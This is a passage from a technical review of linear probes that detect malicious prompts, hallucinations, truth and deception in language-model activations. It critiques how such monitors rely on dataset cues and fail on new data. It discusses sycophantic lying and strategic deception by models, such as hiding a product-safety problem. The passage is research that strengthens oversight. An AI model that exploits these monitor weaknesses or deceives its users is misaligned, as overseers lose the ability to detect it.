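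Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Such shifts lower a pooled AUROC, so they probably explain part of the gap. Ranking is also poor within some datasets. On BIPIA, a collection of emails, code and tables that is 95% malicious, the AUROC is only 0.655.

Single-class datasets can't be the whole cause of the gap. Fomin repeated the comparison on the mixed datasets, and the gap was still 12.5 points on the five other than BIPIA. One of those five is half malicious and half benign, so knowing that a prompt comes from it doesn't help predict its label. Accuracy there still falls from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1%, so the probe must have learnt something specific to the contents of that dataset.

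Fomin also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, which is hard to reconcile with the main results. If the average weights datasets by size, accuracy on BIPIA would have to fall by about 91 points to produce that gap, but the main probe still labels 63% of BIPIA correctly when BIPIA is left out.

Fomin tested whether activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from by training one classifier on raw activations and another on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that decomposes an activation into many rarely active components, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. The classifier named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89.1% with the last layer's raw activations. Fomin's baseline is 5.6%, the accuracy of guessing evenly among the 18 datasets, though always naming the largest would get about 14%.

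Dataset identity is clearly available as a cue, but this doesn't show that the malicious-prompt probe uses it, because any two datasets on different subjects would be easy to tell apart. The probe's weights provide slightly better evidence. About 9.2% of the weight vector's norm lies within the 16 directions that best identify datasets, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

### Which features depend on one dataset

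Fomin's retention metric looks for cues among the individual SAE features. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after dataset $i$ is left out. The retention of the feature is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When datasets are left out one at a time, the weight stays at 1.9 or higher for most of them but drops to 0.1 for one. The feature's retention is then 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05. Retention is negative if the weight changes sign. Fomin treats a feature with retention below 0.5 as a shortcut, meaning that its usefulness depends on one dataset being in the training set.

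Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 in Gemma-3-27B (44%). In Llama-3.1-8B, the proportion ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so anyone who checked only that would have mistaken them for good attack features. One of these six kept just 3% of its weight when a single mixed dataset was left out.

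But low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a dataset cue. A feature that represents attempts to obtain a password would be a good sign of an attack, but its weight would drop sharply if the only password dataset were left out. Fomin traces six shortcuts to that dataset. The metric can also miss cues. If several malicious datasets share a style, a feature for that style will keep its weight when any one of them is left out.

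Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe's inputs lowered its average AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to redundancy, since the probe can use other features instead. Seven attempts to close the gap with standard methods also failed. The study shows a large gap and shortcuts that a probe could use, but a causal link between them is still an inference, and Fomin does not claim one.

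### Task type in hallucination detection

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that models wrote from supplied documents or data. Human annotators marked the answers that the source material did not support. The hallucination rate varied by task. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of answers were hallucinated when the model turned structured data into text, 52% when it answered questions and 46% when it wrote summaries.

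Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that does not use the answer and predicts a hallucination for every data-to-text task and for no other task. Its AUROC on the whole test set was 0.71. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored 0.70, and ReDeEP, a detector that combines the model's attention to the source with the influence of its stored knowledge, scored between 0.73 and 0.75 depending on the version.

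Much of ReDeEP's overall score comes from differences in hallucination rates between tasks. Its token-level version scored 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries, but 0.73 on all three together. The pooled score can be higher than the score on any single task because it also rewards a detector for ranking data-to-text answers, which contain hallucinations more often, above the others. A probe could also use this cue, since a linear probe on the last layer identified the data-to-text prompts, which use the JSON format, with an AUROC of 1.0.

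ReDeEP loses most of its advantage over chance when the task is held constant, which is direct evidence that it relies on a dataset cue. A plain linear probe holds up somewhat better. It scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task and 0.80 overall, so it also uses information that distinguishes answers within a task.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors trained on RAGTruth on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The linear probe scored a near-random 0.51, and the other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They take this as evidence that detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset. But a probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task also scored 0.51 on SQuAD, and it could not have learnt to rely on differences between tasks. Some other cue may be responsible for the failure, or the two datasets may record different kinds of error.

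### Typos and rewording

A probe can also score badly on altered text without relying on any cue, because the activations may no longer separate the classes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tested for this in ten models from four families. The researchers added typos or stray punctuation to true and false statements, changed the word order, inserted negations, or translated the text into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. These probes could use whatever separated true from false in the altered statements, so a low score could not be due to a direction learnt on other text.

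On the simple statements that Azaria and Mitchell collected, a linear probe, a small neural network and a method that asks the model for its verdict all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three scores fell as alterations made the text less probable to the model. The score fell fastest for the verdict method, which has no trained classifier, so difficulty in fitting probes can't be the full explanation. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

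These results show lost separation, which needs a different remedy from a learned cue. Training on a wider range of texts could teach a probe to ignore a cue, but it could not restore information missing from the activation the probe reads.

When trained on negated statements, the small neural network classified them about as well as plain ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that the same kind of classifier failed on negated statements after training on plain ones. Together, the results suggest that negation does not remove the information, and that the earlier classifier failed because of what it learnt from plain statements.

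### Concepts that coincide in training

Format and source cues come from how a dataset was built, and a careful researcher can often remove them. It's harder to separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. For instance, models tend to assign higher probability to true statements, because they learn from text that people mostly wrote sincerely. Negation can reverse this relationship. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between probability and truth is −0.89 for the negated versions of Marks and Tegmark's statements about Spanish words.

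Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset isolates the cue of text probability, because it contains 10,000 nonfactual texts with probable or improbable endings. A probe trained on this dataset resembles the cue-only probe in the worked example, which would explain why the trained probe did well on some datasets and worse than chance on others.

The truth probes that transferred to negated statements may still rely partly on probability. In the worked example, a probe beats chance on the reversed dataset as long as its weight on the cue is less than a third of its weight on truth. A probe near that limit would still lose a lot of accuracy whenever the cue changed.

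Interventions on the model also can't show which concept a direction represents when two concepts coincide in the data, only that the direction affects the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged statements about Spanish words. The mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset, which labels text by how probable it is, moved the model's verdict on false statements 70% of the way to its verdict on true ones. The direction from city statements moved it 77% of the way. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction may have worked so well because probability and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements.

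The same problem arises with instruction-following and truthfulness. GENIES, a 2023 benchmark, tested for it in fine-tuned language models instead of probes. Models based on LLaMA-30B learnt to pick the better of two responses to an instruction. They transferred well across changes that look drastic, such as from English to Spanish or from easy problems to hard ones, averaging 85% accuracy on the examples they were capable of classifying. Other tests used common misconceptions and responses that flatter the user to separate instruction-following from things that usually go with it, and there the average was 53%, about chance. Overall, the models would have transferred better if they had predicted how likely a response was to appear in ordinary training text.

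A better response is usually also a more typical piece of text, in Spanish as in English, so a classifier that detects typical text can still identify better responses when the language changes. Good transfer across a large change of subject or language is therefore weaker evidence that a classifier has learnt the intended concept than it appears.

### Cues without labels

Unsupervised elicitation methods look for truth in a model's activations without labelled examples, which might avoid the problem of misleading labels. In contrast-consistent search, the researcher presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a direction that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A simpler method uses the direction along which the differences between the two versions' activations vary most.

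Neither criterion is specific to truth, so both can find any prominent yes-or-no property. In the worked example, breaking the correlation between cue and label makes a labelled mass-mean probe ignore the cue, because the class averages then differ only in truth. It does not help an unsupervised method that follows the largest variance, which will choose the cue coordinate (variance 10) over the truth coordinate (variance 2) and score 0.50.

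Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the problem on Llama 3.1 8B. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each question from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and added a feature to one of the two at random, so the feature was uncorrelated with correctness. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed them by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think agreement is the most prominent of these features to the model.

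The result was stronger on LIAR, a set of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political stance. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, nearly every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exceptions were methods that combined many high-variance directions. Because the labels are uncorrelated, the match with political stance cannot be a by-product of detecting truth, so this experiment identifies what the methods found instead.

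One method in this comparison was a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's labeled number comparisons, which are unrelated to politics. Training with labels on an easy task evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe will mainly detect truth on a harder one.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in a blog post on the same work titled *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also report poor results on safe and malicious sequences of computer commands, even with equal numbers of each in training. They attribute this partly to answer length.

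### Tests that expose cues

Several standard checks can expose problems with a probe, but they test different explanations for its accuracy, so it can pass some of them while relying almost entirely on a dataset cue.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe's success comes from the activations or from the classifier's flexibility. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. If a probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task, memorisation probably doesn't explain its success. However, this result doesn't show whether the probe relies on a dataset cue. The mass-mean probe in the worked example can't fit arbitrary labels, yet it scores almost 1.00 on the real ones while depending mainly on the cue.

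Controls of this kind also help judge whether a measurement is unusual. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees when developers trained a base model to imitate a stronger reasoning model. This rotation does not appear to be specific to safety, because 38 directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by comparable amounts.

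Training a probe on shuffled labels is a cruder check. Even if the probe fits those labels perfectly in training, it should score about 0.5 on new examples. A clearly higher score suggests a flaw in the evaluation, such as reporting only the layer that did best on the test examples. A score of 0.5 doesn't rule out a cue, because shuffling removes the labels' relation to both the cue and the concept.

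The check is much more useful for collections of datasets if the researcher shuffles labels only within each dataset. This preserves each dataset's share of positives but no other information about the labels, so any remaining performance must come from recognising the dataset. On Fomin's collection, a probe that recognised every dataset perfectly would score about 0.97 on this test, compared with an expected 0.5 under a full shuffle. The test would miss cues within a dataset, such as malicious prompts being longer than benign ones.

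Text-only baselines test whether a probe adds anything to what a simple classifier can get from the words. Dubanowska and colleagues' rule is an extreme case that uses only the type of task. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters. Prompt length alone scored 0.51, so length can't explain the result.

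The probes' advantage over the text-only classifier was less reliable on prompts from another source. Tsatsos applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text-only classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84, with a margin of only 0.03 for the Llama model. At their default threshold, the four probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

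Beating a text-only baseline shows only that a probe uses more than the word or character counts given to that baseline. The extra information could still be a dataset cue, such as an alarming tone, which simple counts may capture poorly. If the baseline matches the probe, there is no evidence that the probe uses anything deeper, but it could still be using different information. Some words are also part of the concept. A request for instructions to build a bomb is malicious partly because of the word "bomb", so a text classifier that relies on that word isn't necessarily exploiting a defect in the dataset.

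The most direct way to test for a suspected cue is to hold it constant or reverse it without changing the concept. XSTest does this with alarming words, and negated statements do it with text probability. If the probe's ranking reverses when the cue does, the probe was almost certainly using that cue. If the ranking holds, the probe doesn't rely heavily on that cue, but it may still rely on untested ones.

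## Whether different tasks encode truth in different directions

A probe trained on data without spurious cues might still fail on new datasets, because a model may represent truth differently in different tasks. Recalling who wrote a novel and calculating a percentage require different computations, and nothing in training forces the model to represent the truth of both answers along the same direction. If the direction differs from task to task, there is no general truth direction for a probe to find, and a developer needs labelled examples from every task the monitor will cover.

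### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on a model's answers to each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, at the token that ends the answer. An earlier layer, the preceding token and two other models gave similar results. Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge, transferred to one another. Probes for biology questions and for arithmetic were not part of this group.

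To explain the failures, they compared the probe directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. Across pairs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it accounted for 35% of the variation.

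The paper's title calls these directions orthogonal, which is too strong for a cosine of 0.4. By comparison, random vectors with 3,584 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value. Azizian and colleagues also treat the geometry as the cause of the failures, which a correlation can't establish. The reported p-value, 0.00004, matches a calculation that treats all 42 ordered pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only seven probes and have only 21 distinct cosines.

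Two further tests also suggest that different tasks encode truth in different directions. For each task, Azizian and colleagues used that task's labels to find the best weighted sum of the other six probe directions, but it still did worse than the task's own probe. They also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a plane. The activations clustered mainly by task, and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

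The clusters are weak evidence that different tasks encode truth in different directions. If the model added one fixed vector to every arithmetic activation, arithmetic would form its own cluster, but each linear probe would still rank the arithmetic answers in the same order.

### Mean differences and individual neurons

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found much smaller cosines between the mass-mean directions of different datasets, averaging about 0.12. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues, using factual and hallucinated texts supplied by the datasets. Sampling noise can't explain the low average, because the directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a cosine of 0.85.

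Lee and colleagues conclude that different types of hallucination probably have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also have the same format, source of answers and labelling rules. Any cue from these would keep the direction steady within TruthfulQA and change it between datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the direction changed because of the type of hallucination or because of such a cue.

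In a small pilot in the same study, changing only the source of the answers was enough to make a truth direction fail. Lee and colleagues fitted a direction to TruthfulQA's supplied answers and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated for TruthfulQA. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance, and the directions for supplied and generated answers were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.095.

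Lee and colleagues also report that removing the mass-mean direction reduces detection to chance, which they take as evidence that a single component dominates the signal. This would happen in almost any dataset, because removing the difference between the class averages makes them equal, and logistic regression then has no difference in averages to use. It would happen even in the encyclopaedia-and-forum example, where two independent features separate the classes.

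Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer with individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward network. They measured each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the length of its output weight vector. They then trained a sparse classifier to predict from a small set of neurons whether the model's answer was wrong. Across five models and six subjects, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject the classifier was trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. Transfer was better between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72 in the two directions.

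Some scores were far below chance. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in the other. However, this classifier scored only 0.56 on code itself, so it had hardly learnt to detect errors. It may have detected something simpler, such as which answer the model gave. If a model says "yes" too often in a yes-or-no task, its "yes" answers will mostly be wrong, whereas in a task where it says "no" too often, its "no" answers will mostly be wrong.

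These neuron experiments also help interpret a result from Azizian and colleagues, who trained sparse probes by replacing the L2 penalty with $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes performed about as well as ordinary ones, but most pairs of probes for different tasks shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates. This is strong evidence for separate encodings only if two sparse probes for the same task would overlap much more.

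Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds and measured the number of neurons chosen in both runs as a share of those chosen in either. The average was 0.467, so two equally large sets would share about 64% of their neurons. Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five overlapping parts of the same data and found that only four of the top 20 neurons recurred. They also got an average AUROC of 0.84 from 100 neurons picked at random.

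When a signal is spread over many coordinates, a sparse probe needs only a few of them, and small changes can alter which ones it picks. The fair baseline for the 15% overlap is therefore the overlap between two probes for the same task, which may be well below 100%. Probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions overlapped by just over 30% and still transferred well.

### Statements that transfer and lies that do not

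In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer across very different subjects. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, the probe for definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

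Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method with the best average transfer among these same datasets, which will have raised the scores somewhat. The statements are also short and mostly similar in form, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote four of the five datasets. Even so, a score of 0.99 is hard to explain if different kinds of truth have separate encodings.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's preferred answer. They compared these lies with cases where the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

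Ying and colleagues produce "expectation-inverted" lies by prompting the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the instruction, so they count it as a lie, which reverses the relation between the label and literal truth. A perfect detector of literal truth should score near 0 on this dataset, and a perfect detector of broken expectations near 1. A score of 0.55 is close to neither, but because the labeled property has changed so much, the drop from 0.99 can't be attributed to the encoding alone.

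The sycophancy result is a fairer test. The model deferred to an expert more often when it was less confident, so it might have come to represent the expert's answer as true. But the result was much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Every switch was then from a right answer to a wrong one, which a general truth probe should have detected.

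The failure also depends partly on the model's training. Probes trained on the other truth types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base 70B Llama model, but 0.62 in the version further trained as an assistant. A cue in the wording of the questions would not by itself explain this difference, though the examples may differ between the two versions because the labels depend on each model's own answers. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

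### Why a low cosine can mislead

The truth probes in this experiment transferred well, but the ordinary cosines between them were near zero for most pairs of datasets. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the activation space. Each activation had 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions. The activations hardly vary along the remaining directions, so a probe can have large weights there that change the ordinary cosine without much effect on the probe's scores.

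Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The top of this fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore simply the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test examples.

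Take two probes, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and test data whose three coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100, 1 and 1. The ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1\cdot1+3\cdot0+0\cdot3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.10,$$

which suggests that the probes have almost nothing in common. The weighted cosine is

$$\frac{100\cdot1\cdot1}{\sqrt{100+9}\,\sqrt{100+9}}=\frac{100}{109}=0.92,$$

so they rank the examples almost alike. Suppose that the average true and false statements are 18 apart on the first coordinate, which would account for 81 of its 100 units of variance if the classes are equally common. Both probes then have an AUROC of 0.99.

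Two probes can also have a high ordinary cosine when their scores are uncorrelated. For example, with variances of 100 and 1, the probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores are uncorrelated because their weighted cosine is 0.

Across their pairs of datasets, Ying and colleagues found that the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They leave the reason for this nearly straight-line relationship to future work. The Gaussian model from earlier in this report offers an explanation. Suppose that the classes are equally common and the target's own probe is the best possible, with class averages $D$ standard deviations apart. If a transferred probe separates them by $r$ standard deviations, then

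$$\cos_\Sigma=\frac{r/\sqrt{1+r^2/4}}{D/\sqrt{1+D^2/4}},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

For $D=3$, weighted cosines of 0.29, 0.54 and 0.85 correspond to AUROCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92, respectively. All three AUROCs are within about 0.01 of a straight line that runs from an AUROC of 0.50 at a cosine of 0 to 0.98 at a cosine of 1.

We would therefore expect the close fit whenever the target probes are nearly optimal and have similar ceilings. A developer also can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will transfer to a new task, because computing it requires the target task's own probe. Anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure the AUROC directly.

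A low ordinary cosine thus doesn't prove that two tasks encode truth separately, so the cosines that Azizian and colleagues report aren't enough evidence on their own. This problem doesn't affect their transfer matrix, which records how well each probe ranked right and wrong answers, and many of the probes ranked them badly.

### General and narrower directions

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. They tested this by erasing all linear information about one kind of truth from the activations, then training new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still perfectly separated true from false statements in their own training domains. They transferred to some domains but not others, which suggests that a few domains share some truth information that isn't general.

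In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues removed directions that worked across all or several domains, then trained probes on one domain at a time. They found directions that were accurate in that domain and near chance elsewhere. But a direction that tracked a cue specific to one dataset would give the same result, and they acknowledge that their generated statements may contain spurious features.

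They also added these directions to an 8B Llama model's activations while it answered factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, but they are some evidence that the domain-specific directions are part of how the model handles truth, since we wouldn't expect a formatting cue to help with factual questions.

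The account in *Truth is Universal* is simpler and gives an exact form for the general direction. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ by

$$\hat a_{ij}=\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the truth direction whose sign flips when statements are negated. Ordinary least squares finds the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that best fit the activations.

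The true and false averages differ by $2(t_G+t_P)$ on plain statements and by $2(t_G-t_P)$ on negated ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements learns a mixture of $t_G$ and $t_P$. This explains the failure on negation that Levinstein and Herrmann reported. Two kinds of statement can also have orthogonal probe directions and still share a truth direction. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are orthogonal and equally long, then $t_G+t_P$ and $t_G-t_P$ are orthogonal too, and the cosine between the two probes is 0, even though a probe along $t_G$ works on both kinds of statement.

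This is close to what happens in real models. Poulis and colleagues measured shares of truth-related variance in an 8B Llama model that imply a cosine between the plain and negated directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and near 0 at layer 12. *Truth is Universal* reports that, in an earlier 8B Llama model, the general direction at layer 12 separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when plain and negated statements are tested together.

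The researchers then looked for more truth directions. They subtracted each dataset's average activation from its activations, averaged the results separately for true and false statements, and measured how these averages varied. Two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance. Adding statements joined with "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce an important third direction.

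Their classifier uses the general direction together with a direction that separates plain from negated statements. Trained only on simple statements, it correctly labelled 94% of 104 unambiguous replies from role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent answering a question about termites, while logistic regression correctly labelled 79%.

Narrower truth directions can exist alongside a general one. After the researchers removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it failed on other topics. They infer that some features correlate with truth only within a topic, and they claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. Their data are mostly simple factual statements, so we can't tell from their results whether the errors in Azizian and colleagues' arithmetic and biology answers lie along $t_G$.

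### One dimension or several for deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception occupies one direction or several in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained probes on only the top principal components of the activations, the directions along which they vary most. Across the models, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 with one component and from 0.91 to 0.99 with five. Kumar concluded that deception does not lie along a single direction.

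The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The top principal component is the direction of greatest variation, which may be unrelated to deception. Suppose deceptive and honest replies differ only along one coordinate with a variance of 2, while an unrelated coordinate has a variance of 100. A probe on the top component would score 0.50, and adding the second would raise the score to 0.92, even though deception occupies one direction. In any case, a linear probe on five components projects each activation onto one direction, and so does the full probe that scored at least 0.998.

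Kumar's search for a significant subspace is no more informative. Kumar took the difference between the activations in each deceptive-honest pair and measured how much these differences varied along each principal component. He then compared this variation with that of the same differences after randomly reversing their signs. No component exceeded the threshold in any test, not even one that accounted for 90% of the variance.

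But standard principal component analysis subtracts the average difference before it measures variance. This removes what the real differences have in common, but almost nothing from the scrambled data, where the random signs make the average cancel. If each reversal applies to a whole difference vector, the real data can hardly ever show more variance than the scrambled data, however clear the deception direction is. The reported ratios of real variance to the threshold all lie between 0.80 and 1.00, as expected in that case.

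Kumar's transfer scores are better evidence against a general deception probe. The three datasets contain lies told on system-prompt instructions, role-played lies, and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the models.

| Model and training data | Tested on requested lies | Tested on role-played lies | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
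| 4B, requested lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 4B, role-played lies | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| 4B, contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| 27B, requested lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| 27B, role-played lies | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| 27B, contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Separate directions alone would give a score of about 0.5, so they don't easily explain a score of 0.147. The probe must be using a feature whose relation to the label has reversed, either a dataset cue or something like $t_P$.

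Each probe read the layer that worked best on its own training data, so Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best on the target. This reportedly lowered the 27B model's average transfer AUROC slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574. However, the six transfer scores for that model in the table average 0.42, so the 0.602 figure is inconsistent with the main results.

### Telling separate directions from a hidden common one

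Suppose that the average true and false activations in dataset $i$ differ by

$$d_i=g+f_i,$$

where $g$ is common to every dataset and $f_i$ is peculiar to this one. If each task has its own encoding, $g$ is close to zero and $f_i$ is how the model represents truth in that task. If cues are hiding a common direction, $g$ is substantial and $f_i$ comes from how someone built the dataset. A mass-mean probe sees only the sum. Two datasets with $d_1=(2,6,0)$ and $d_2=(2,0,6)$ have an identical truth component, the 2, but their probes have a cosine of 0.10. With noise of unit variance in each coordinate, each probe scores only 0.67 on the other dataset.

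Changing the format while keeping the task can help separate the explanations. If the probe direction moves, at least part of $f_i$ comes from the format. Lee and colleagues' pilot with generated answers does this, though generated errors may also differ in nature from supplied ones. In a cleaner test, Poulis and colleagues put a short question before the same statements about cities, and the direction turned by almost a right angle. Probes can evidently be nearly orthogonal even when the task stays the same.

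The reverse test changes the task while keeping the format, length and source of the answers as similar as possible. If a probe then transfers poorly, but a fresh probe trained on the new task does well, that would favour separate encodings. The counting statements in Poulis and colleagues' study come fairly close to this test. A probe trained on two-city lists did much worse on five-city lists than a fresh probe, even though the template and type of fact were the same. The lists differed in length, but it is difficult to think of a cue that would explain the whole gap. Azizian and colleagues' datasets differ in subject, format and length together, so their matrix can't settle the question.

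A probe can succeed on all its training tasks even if they encode truth in different directions. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their domains together worked on all of them, which they take as confirmation that general directions exist. A general direction does exist in the sense that one projection separates every domain, but it could be a sum of unrelated directions, as they acknowledge. If two tasks had the orthogonal directions $d_1=(3,0)$ and $d_2=(0,3)$, the probe (1, 1) would still score 0.93 on both.

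The two explanations do make different predictions about a task left out of training. Suppose that each task has a truth component of 2 and a cue of 6 in a coordinate of its own, with unit noise throughout. A mass-mean probe trained on $n$ such tasks adds up the truth components, while each cue appears only once. On a new task its AUROC is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2n}{\sqrt{2\,(n^2+9n)}}\right).$$

If the tasks have nothing in common, the AUROC stays at 0.50 however many are in the training set.

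| Number of training tasks | AUROC on a new task, common direction hidden by cues | AUROC on a new task, separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

In this example, a truth-only probe would score 0.92 on the new task, and the task's own mass-mean probe, which can use its cue, would score almost 1.00. No weighted sum of the probes from the six training tasks can do better than 0.81. A large gap therefore remains with six training tasks even when a common direction exists. Azizian and colleagues also had six, so their failure to rebuild a task's direction from the others is compatible with both explanations. Testing whether performance on new tasks keeps rising would require many more training tasks with different cues.

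## Deception probes and the source of their training examples

A researcher can check whether a statement is true in an encyclopaedia, but labelling it as deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. Suppose a model tells a customer that a product recall had nothing to do with safety. The reply is deceptive if the model knows about a contamination problem and is trying to hide it, but arguably not if the model believes the exchange is fictional.

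A researcher can train a probe for bulleted lists on any text that contains a list, whoever wrote it, but pasting a lie into a model's context doesn't make the model deceptive. Models trained to be honest assistants also seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers usually instruct them to lie, give them a deceitful character to play, or supply lies that someone else wrote. These examples are off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not produce them in the normal course of its behaviour. (Some researchers use the term more narrowly and count anything the model generated as on-policy, even if a prompt called for the lie.) In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

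### Instructed dishonesty

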